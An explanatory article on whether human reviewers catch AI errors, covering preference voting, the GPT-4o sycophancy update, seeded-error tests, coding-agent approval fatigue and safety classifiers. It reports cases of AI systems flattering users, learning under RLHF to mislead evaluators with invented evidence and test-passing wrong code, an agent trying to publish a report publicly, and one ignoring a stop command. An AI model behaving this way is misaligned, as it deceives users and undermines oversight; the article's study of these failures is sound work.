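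Models that voters liked were only slightly more accurate than the rest, and Arena calls the two qualities "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor guide to the other. Most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more. Voters weren't necessarily rewarding errors, since a long and helpful answer has more chances to be wrong than a refusal, which contains no false claims but is no use to anyone.

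Users can now switch on a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25 per cent. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), this weight is meant to be enough to keep inaccurate models from the top. This ranking is not the default, so most visitors still see one based on preference.

A much smaller check shows how voters miss such errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations that users had rated. Twelve of them included factual claims, and 9 of those 12 contained an error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics caught the model inventing things, but only by questioning it repeatedly.

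### When approval becomes the training target

Developers also use votes to train models. They usually start by training a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, often with the same Bradley–Terry formula applied to single answers instead of whole models. They then adjust the AI model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Random votes weaken the preferences the reward model learns, but on average they don't bias them. A shared preference for length or flattery does bias the reward model, and training then pushes the AI model toward answers that score well because they are long or flattering. Such a preference therefore changes what future models write, as well as misplacing existing models on a leaderboard.

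The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimized for Arena's leaderboard, which ranks models by votes. The ordinary version did much worse there.

In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. In the second round, each agent received the votes on its own assistant to train on and had three more days to improve it. With style control, eight of the ten assistants gained on a reference model trained by NVIDIA, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Results on standard tests barely changed, and the assistants that gained more votes were not the ones that improved on the tests.

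The assistant that gained the most went from 207 points behind the reference model to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of that gain may reflect better answers, because 61 tokens is too short for many questions. The agents could use any training method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the votes. Still, it shows that a model can become more popular without becoming measurably more capable.

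Popularity may be a better training target for pictures than for text. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million votes and explicit quality criteria. One of the generators reached second place on its leaderboard. People can judge much of what matters in a picture by looking at it, but they cannot check a medical claim or a program that way. At least one experiment found that training on human approval can make errors in text harder for people to notice.

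### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of this kind involved GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

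OpenAI blamed the thumbs data only in part. It said that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company also saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes. It also defended the thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

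The tests before the release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and their ratings and behaviour suggested they liked it. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

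More careful reading might not have prevented this. A person can read every word of a flattering answer and sincerely approve of it, and the harm may appear only when they act on the advice. The testers who noticed the problem were judging how the model should behave, while the thumbs ratings measured whether people were pleased. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user ratings are good.

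## Testing whether careful readers catch the errors

A person can read an entire answer and still miss its errors. To find out how often this happens, an organization can plant errors in some answers, mix these with the ordinary ones and let the reviewers work as usual. It then records how many planted errors they catch, how many correct answers they reject and how long they take. The reviewers may know about the tests, but if they can tell which answers contain planted errors, they will read those more closely. Someone also has to keep a list of the altered answers and withdraw any that the reviewers approve.

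Waiting for errors to turn up by themselves takes too long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so a single miss would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 deliberately planted errors, their catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 42 to 75 per cent. That is enough to show that they miss many errors, but too imprecise to show whether a training course has raised their catch rate from 60 to 70 per cent. If they catch 180 of 300, the interval narrows to between 54 and 65 per cent.

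A catch rate means little without the false alarms. In the table, three reviewers each read 30 seeded errors and 200 correct answers.

| Reviewer | Seeded errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to reject | 18 (60%) | 10 (5%) |
| Quick to reject | 24 (80%) | 30 (15%) |
| Rejects everything | 30 (100%) | 200 (100%) |

The reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate without having checked anything. The other two are about equally good at telling right from wrong, and differ only in how suspicious an answer must look before they reject it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates the two qualities:

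sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into the matching point on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Both reviewers have a sensitivity of about 1.9, but the slow one has a threshold of 0.7 and the quick one a threshold of 0.1. Which reviewer is more useful depends on how much harm comes from missing an error and how much from rejecting a correct answer. Among 1,000 answers of which 20 are wrong, the quick one would catch four more errors than the slow one but also reject 98 more correct answers.

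Counting false alarms requires answers that are known to be correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. A reviewer who objects to an unaltered paper may therefore be right, so testers have to verify the "correct" items beforehand or have an expert check each rejection.

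The result also depends on which errors the organization plants. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers changed a figure so that it contradicted the results of the paper under review, strengthened claims beyond the evidence and reversed statements about the method. A test can also include omissions, such as a missing safety warning. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions. People may also find omissions hard to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Errors that earlier reviewers caught are easy to reuse, but they inflate the catch rate because they exclude the errors those reviewers missed. Errors that users discovered after publication make a harder and fairer test.

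### Why people miss rare errors

Airport screeners searching luggage for weapons and radiologists searching scans for tumours nearly always find nothing. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer. In research on monitoring, people watching for brief signals also detected rare ones less often. Unlike those signals, a scan stays in view until the radiologist decides to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. An answer also stays in view until its reader moves on.

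*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's sensitivity did not change significantly, but their threshold for reporting a target rose sharply. In the table's terms, rarity makes a reviewer who is quick to reject behave like one who is slow to reject. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professional screeners or radiologists. The average effect may be exaggerated, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

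Boredom may be part of the reason people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in a tenth for others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when the T was rare. But the researchers could not control whose mind wandered or when, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the mind wandering and the misses.

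Adding reviewers helps only if each is right more often than not. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1 per cent of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If three independent voters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

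p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. When cancerous cells made up a quarter or half of the images, majority votes did reduce the number of misses.

Seeded errors can themselves make reviewers more alert. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in a tenth of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the task or in one block, helped the students find more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent.

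A second experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared among the added displays. A company that plants only wrong numbers as test errors may therefore make its reviewers better at finding wrong numbers but few other errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting known cases did not raise sensitivity above that of two independent readings.

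Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted their threshold further when they got feedback after every search, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback on test items works differently if errors are common among them. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Cancerous cells always made up 20 per cent of the images that needed labels. People missed fewer of these when the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the test images, which came with feedback, from 20 to 50 per cent. Part of this gain came from a lower threshold for calling a cell cancerous, which also brings more false alarms.

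If an organization seeds so many errors that reviewers start to expect them, the measured catch rate will be higher than in ordinary work. Keeping seeded errors to 2 per cent of what people read avoids most of this distortion, but a test with 30 errors then requires reading 1,500 answers, which takes 200 hours at 8 minutes each. A site with 200 volunteers who each give 30 minutes a day could finish in two days. A single volunteer would need 400 days, so the test is hardly practical for measuring individuals.

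All these experiments used pictures, and people reading text may behave differently, though the conditions are similar. Naito cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained hallucinations (invented statements) in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent, and argues that people checking item by item miss errors this rare. Qualified readers sometimes miss errors that a database search would expose. In one case Naito describes, a lawyer submitted a filing that cited court decisions that did not exist. Neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on those decisions in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

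### How many wrong answers people accept

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow and checked its answers by hand. They found incorrect information in 52 per cent of the answers. That figure is out of date, because the model was GPT-3.5, from 2022 and 2023, but the researchers also tested whether people noticed the errors.

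Twelve people, most of them students, each had 20 minutes to judge pairs of answers, one by ChatGPT and one by a person. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They failed to recognize incorrect answers 39 per cent of the time. They rated only 56 pairs in total, about five each, and ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. That suggests they saw about 35 wrong ChatGPT answers, in which case the true failure rate could be between roughly 25 and 55 per cent.

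The participants weren't just skimming, since every one of them copied code from at least one answer and tested it. When the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. But people who knew a topic better were not significantly less likely to miss errors, though the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference. Errors were also common in the test, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. People who see only one wrong answer in fifty might miss a larger share of the errors.

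An AI model can also become better at giving wrong answers that people accept as correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained them on human approval or a substitute for it. For questions about a long text, one version used a reward model trained on careful judgements of similar answers, and another used one trained on Arena's votes. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests.

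They then hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the programs. These evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Time limit | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
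| Questions, trained on Arena votes | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

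The question-answering results are weak evidence about careful reading, because the evaluators had only three minutes and the texts averaged 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, which take roughly 16 minutes to read at normal speed. The programming test was fairer, because the evaluators could run the programs and spent a little over nine minutes on each. They caught 70 per cent of the wrong programs before the model's training and 52 per cent after it.

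Wen and colleagues used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. They also rewarded some models for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The danger therefore comes from rewarding answers that people approve of, and developers can reduce it where they can reliably test correctness.

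More recent experiments have planted errors instead of relying on a model's own mistakes. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could look anywhere else for the answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some participants checked regardless of the question, while others never checked. Whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the answer itself.

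Half the participants had a chatbot with a warm, friendly style, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with the neutral one. Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose where to look, so those who consulted a second AI may have differed in other ways. Each question also paid only £0.10, which is little reason to spend several minutes checking.

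The way people work with a chatbot can reveal who is likely to accept its errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked on a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan with a chatbot in which the researchers had planted plausible false statements. Those who accepted more of these statements tended to skip reading the task and copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement and then used it anyway. More careful participants worked out what the task required and took only the relevant sentences. An organization could look for these patterns in its own logs, but they are only hints, since someone who copies a whole paragraph may have read it first.

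### Polished drafts

In an experiment reported in 2026, the software company Atlassian tested whether polish hides errors in human work. It asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing the number of requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two serious flaws. It included no plan for getting employees to use the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests. One group saw a rough version, another saw a version polished by an AI tool, and a third saw the polished version with the label "Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

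Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22 per cent less likely to point out the missing plan and 15 per cent less likely to point out the wrong measure. These are relative changes, and Atlassian's account does not give the catch rates. If 50 per cent of the rough version's reviewers had noticed the missing plan, for example, 39 per cent of the unlabelled polished version's reviewers would have noticed it. The label almost entirely removed the effect. Polish made little difference to whether managers and people over 45 spotted the flaws, but younger and entry-level staff caught fewer of them when the version was polished.

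Reviewers of the polished version did not rush: they spent 62 per cent more time on it and read 31 per cent more slowly. The slower reading doesn't account for all the extra time, so the polished text was probably longer as well. Extra length and business jargon could have hidden the flaws as much as the tidy appearance did. Reviewers were also 18 per cent less willing to give feedback. Some may have noticed a flaw and kept quiet because the proposal looked finished, which would explain why a label that invited criticism worked so well.

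This was a company study of a single document, and an AI system classified the reviewers' written comments. But Atlassian assigned reviewers to the versions at random, and those who read the unlabelled polished version missed both flaws more often. Trying a label takes almost no effort, and a team can test whether it works by seeding errors in its own documents.

### Whether people still improve the work of stronger models

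Reviewers often edit a draft as well as judging it. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) of Yale tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks from their professions. Some worked alone, and the others had one of 13 AI models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had the models' own answers graded.

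| Who produced the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | about 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | about 5 to 6 |
| People with a weaker or a stronger model | about 4.3 in both cases |

The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, but the grades of people working with a model did not rise. Merali concludes that people improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse, lowering their quality towards that of the people's own work.

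Poor questions, rather than editing, may have lowered the grades. Participants talked to the model through a chat window and may never have seen an answer as good as the one Merali graded separately. Pay could also partly explain the result. Participants earned $15 for any acceptable result and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so they had no financial reason to aim higher than 5. But their average grade of about 4.3 was below even that, and anyone with a draft worth a 6 could usually have earned the bonus by submitting it unchanged.

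In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that stronger models did lead to better work, with grades rising by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in training compute. The later result, then, doesn't hold for every profession. This may be because translators can compare each sentence with the original, while consultants often have nothing similar to check a report against, but neither trial tested this explanation.

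Neither trial measured whether people caught errors. If an editor removed the one dangerous mistake in a report but made the prose slightly worse, the average grade would barely show the benefit. Still, the Yale result suggests that human edits can do harm. Replacing a correct passage with a wrong one is worse than raising a false alarm, so a test with seeded errors should also count the mistakes that reviewers introduce.

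### Why checking is hard, and when people do it

Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the effort of checking AI output the "verification burden". In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association, she explains that people usually know when something they are writing is finished, but a checker has no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Lijo's formula for the best reading time would give a reviewer a stopping point, but only if they know how common errors are and how long they take to find.

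Finding an error also creates work, because someone has to correct it and then check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it took more effort. People who check answers day after day and find nothing have nothing to show for their time, and they may gradually pay less attention, as an older study of automated decision systems found.

Feigh also points to research showing that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. This fits the reasons Kabir's participants gave for trusting wrong answers. It explains Atlassian's result less well, because reviewers there read the polished draft more slowly. That draft may have seemed trustworthy because it looked finished, even though it was harder to read.

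In a global survey described in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025), 66 per cent of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. But this includes anyone who had ever done so, perhaps for an unimportant email, and it doesn't measure how often they did it when an error would have been serious.

According to Feigh, people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefits. If so, they should check more when it is easy or when an error matters, and some evidence supports this. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking meant setting up the code to run it or reading long documentation. Participants asked for links to the official documentation and a way to run code beside the answer. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*,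 people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were all the same. However, a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

These results count against the view that people are simply unable to check AI output. If people check poorly partly because checking takes effort, an organization can improve their checking by making errors easier to test for and by rewarding reviewers who find them. It should also reduce rewards for false alarms, since paying only for errors caught would encourage reviewers to reject everything.

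General warnings and training seem to help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not make them less likely to be misled by particular false statements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an analysis of randomized trials in which efforts to improve scientific reviewers' reviews raised quality by only 0.20 standard deviations.

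More effort isn't always enough either. Wen and colleagues paid their readers twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one, and gave the programmers an even larger bonus for being right and certain. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. They still accepted more of its wrong programs, because these passed the simple tests that people tend to write. The full set of tests that came with each problem was harder and exposed the faults.

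## Measuring attention when people approve an agent's actions

An AI agent can do damage while it is still working, before thorough tests can expose faults in the finished program. A programmer gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. In its most cautious setting, the agent stops before each command or edit, shows the proposed action, and waits for the programmer to approve or refuse it. Most requests are for routine actions, such as running tests or installing a library. A few are for actions that would delete work or send private data to a public site, and these requests can look much like the rest.

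Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users to approve actions by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeatedly clicking to approve actions leads to approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, sees the same weakness. In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, an AI model called a classifier decides which actions are too dangerous to run. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November.

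### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. The company's earlier article gave 93 per cent. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve commands without reviewing them. That may well be true, but the rate alone can't show it, because careful users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

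Users who catch very different shares of dangerous requests can have the same approval rate. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that two users each refuse about 3 per cent of the harmless ones. Both will approve about 97 per cent of all requests, even if one refuses every dangerous request and the other refuses only one in seven. People also often refuse a harmless request because they want the agent to do something else.

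The rate also leaves out actions that users let the agent take without asking. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so developers of these tools shouldn't take them as proof that the user trusts the agent.

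### Testing people with a dangerous request

A better way to measure attention is to plant a request that everyone should refuse, much as an organization plants errors among answers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

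Just 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and a tester, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943.

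Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 per cent of the testers who saw the command early in a session approved it. Regular breaks might prevent the decline, but testers would still approve about five in six dangerous commands.

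The testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Some may have recognized the danger and approved the command anyway because they assumed nothing real was at risk. Programmers would probably look harder if their own database were at stake. But the testers could have noticed as many dangerous commands as the classifier did only if 794 of the 910 who approved did so knowingly. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

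Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. The comparison leaves out false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that catches 89 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of harmless ones would block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000. A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

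The study compared the classifier with ordinary testers, not with people who read every command carefully. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for careful reviewers and should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, but it is weaker. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But the company did not assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each group.

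### Whether fewer, larger decisions help

Claude Code can also present a plan for a task before starting it. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They very likely read at least some of the plans, given how many they rejected. The difference suggests that people pay more attention when they make fewer decisions about larger pieces of work.

But plans differ from commands in other ways. A user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often users catch unsafe plans.

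Plans are also easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval requests show only a raw one-line command, which gives the user less information than a plan or a marked-up list of changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the request told the user too little. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive user can't judge the request without opening the file.

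In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people refuse more when they see fewer requests. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

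| How participants gave permission | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model let some actions through and asked about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| They set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 11 | 40% |

People who saw 10 requests spent about 12 seconds on each, while those who saw 18 spent 8. Seven of the 10 requests should have been refused, yet the people who saw 10 didn't refuse more of them. Setting rules in advance, which is a larger decision, worked less well. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested when the assistant asked.

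A session with 18 actions is too short to show what happens after 50 requests. Participants may also have welcomed some of the extra actions, since nearly all approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. So the experiment gives reason not to assume that fewer requests help, though they still might over a long working day.

Approving a plan also can't cover what an agent does when the plan fails. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. The user could have approved a sensible plan to upload the report without any hint that this might happen. Plans give people a good chance to correct an agent's direction, but individual commands still need to be checked.

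### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

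People may switch off approval requests because they now monitor the agent's work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic prefers this explanation to the alternative, that people gradually stop caring what the agent does and no longer read the requests. The extra interruptions support Anthropic's explanation, because a person who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt.

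People who let the agent run without approving each action can object only by interrupting it, so some of the rise in interruptions may be objections they would otherwise have made by refusing a request. People also interrupt for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who distrust it may stop using it long before their 750th session.

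*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found no sign that those who gave agents more freedom replaced approval with other kinds of oversight. They tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use safeguards. Although 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, only 20 per cent kept or checked a log of its actions.

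Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving commands. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be chance. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

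Monitoring also works only if the user can stop the agent in time. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions by agents that other companies had built on its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four that nobody can undo.

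Neither of Anthropic's studies measured whether people who monitor an agent notice dangerous actions. Researchers could test this by planting a dangerous action in a session without approval requests and recording whether the user interrupts before it would have taken effect.

### How people review code written by AI

Code usually gets another check before it becomes part of a shared program. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a person or an agent proposes a change by opening a "pull request". Others can then comment on the change, ask for corrections, or approve it before someone merges it into the program.

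Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. That figure alone is misleading because some projects review very little code of any kind. The table covers only projects that had pull requests from both agents and people.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by agents | Written by people |
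|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI systems | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person | 30% | 31% |

People in these projects took part in reviewing agents' work almost as often as human work, but they didn't always evaluate it. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as a command to fix an error, compared with 2 per cent of those on human pull requests.

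Human review of agents' work has also become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent in early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests written by humans. This is evidence against the idea that people give up checking as the amount of AI-written code grows.

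Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on how they classify the developer who set the agent to work. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40 per cent of agents' pull requests; the corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5 per cent. The developer didn't write the agent's code, so reading it is a real check, but not an independent one. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no feedback from other people on 79 per cent of merged pull requests that a person and an AI system had produced together.

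Review time is hard to interpret because a quick merge can mean that the code was simple, that it was good, or that nobody read it. Agents' pull requests on GitHub generally merge faster than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests also attract less discussion, even per line of code. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered received more comments than human ones. Counting comments from AI reviewers could explain some of the disagreement, since Duma and colleagues found that AI systems wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on agents' work. Studies also disagree on whether agents propose larger or smaller changes than people do.

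*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found a different pattern at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This would be expected if reviewers took the work seriously but had too much of it. Reversals and follow-up fixes showed no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company later began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened many of the waits.

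The best evidence that reviewers become less strict comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the share of approvals rose from 28 to 42 per cent, and the number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent. The proposed code changes had not become smaller, and approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over those months. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload are the most likely explanation.

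The agents also improved during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. If the code was getting better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Better code also needs fewer comments, so the drop in comments is only weak evidence of carelessness. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used the same reviews and found that the remaining comments were as long and as specific as before. That suggests the people who still commented were reading the code, but it doesn't show whether those who approved without a comment were reading it too.

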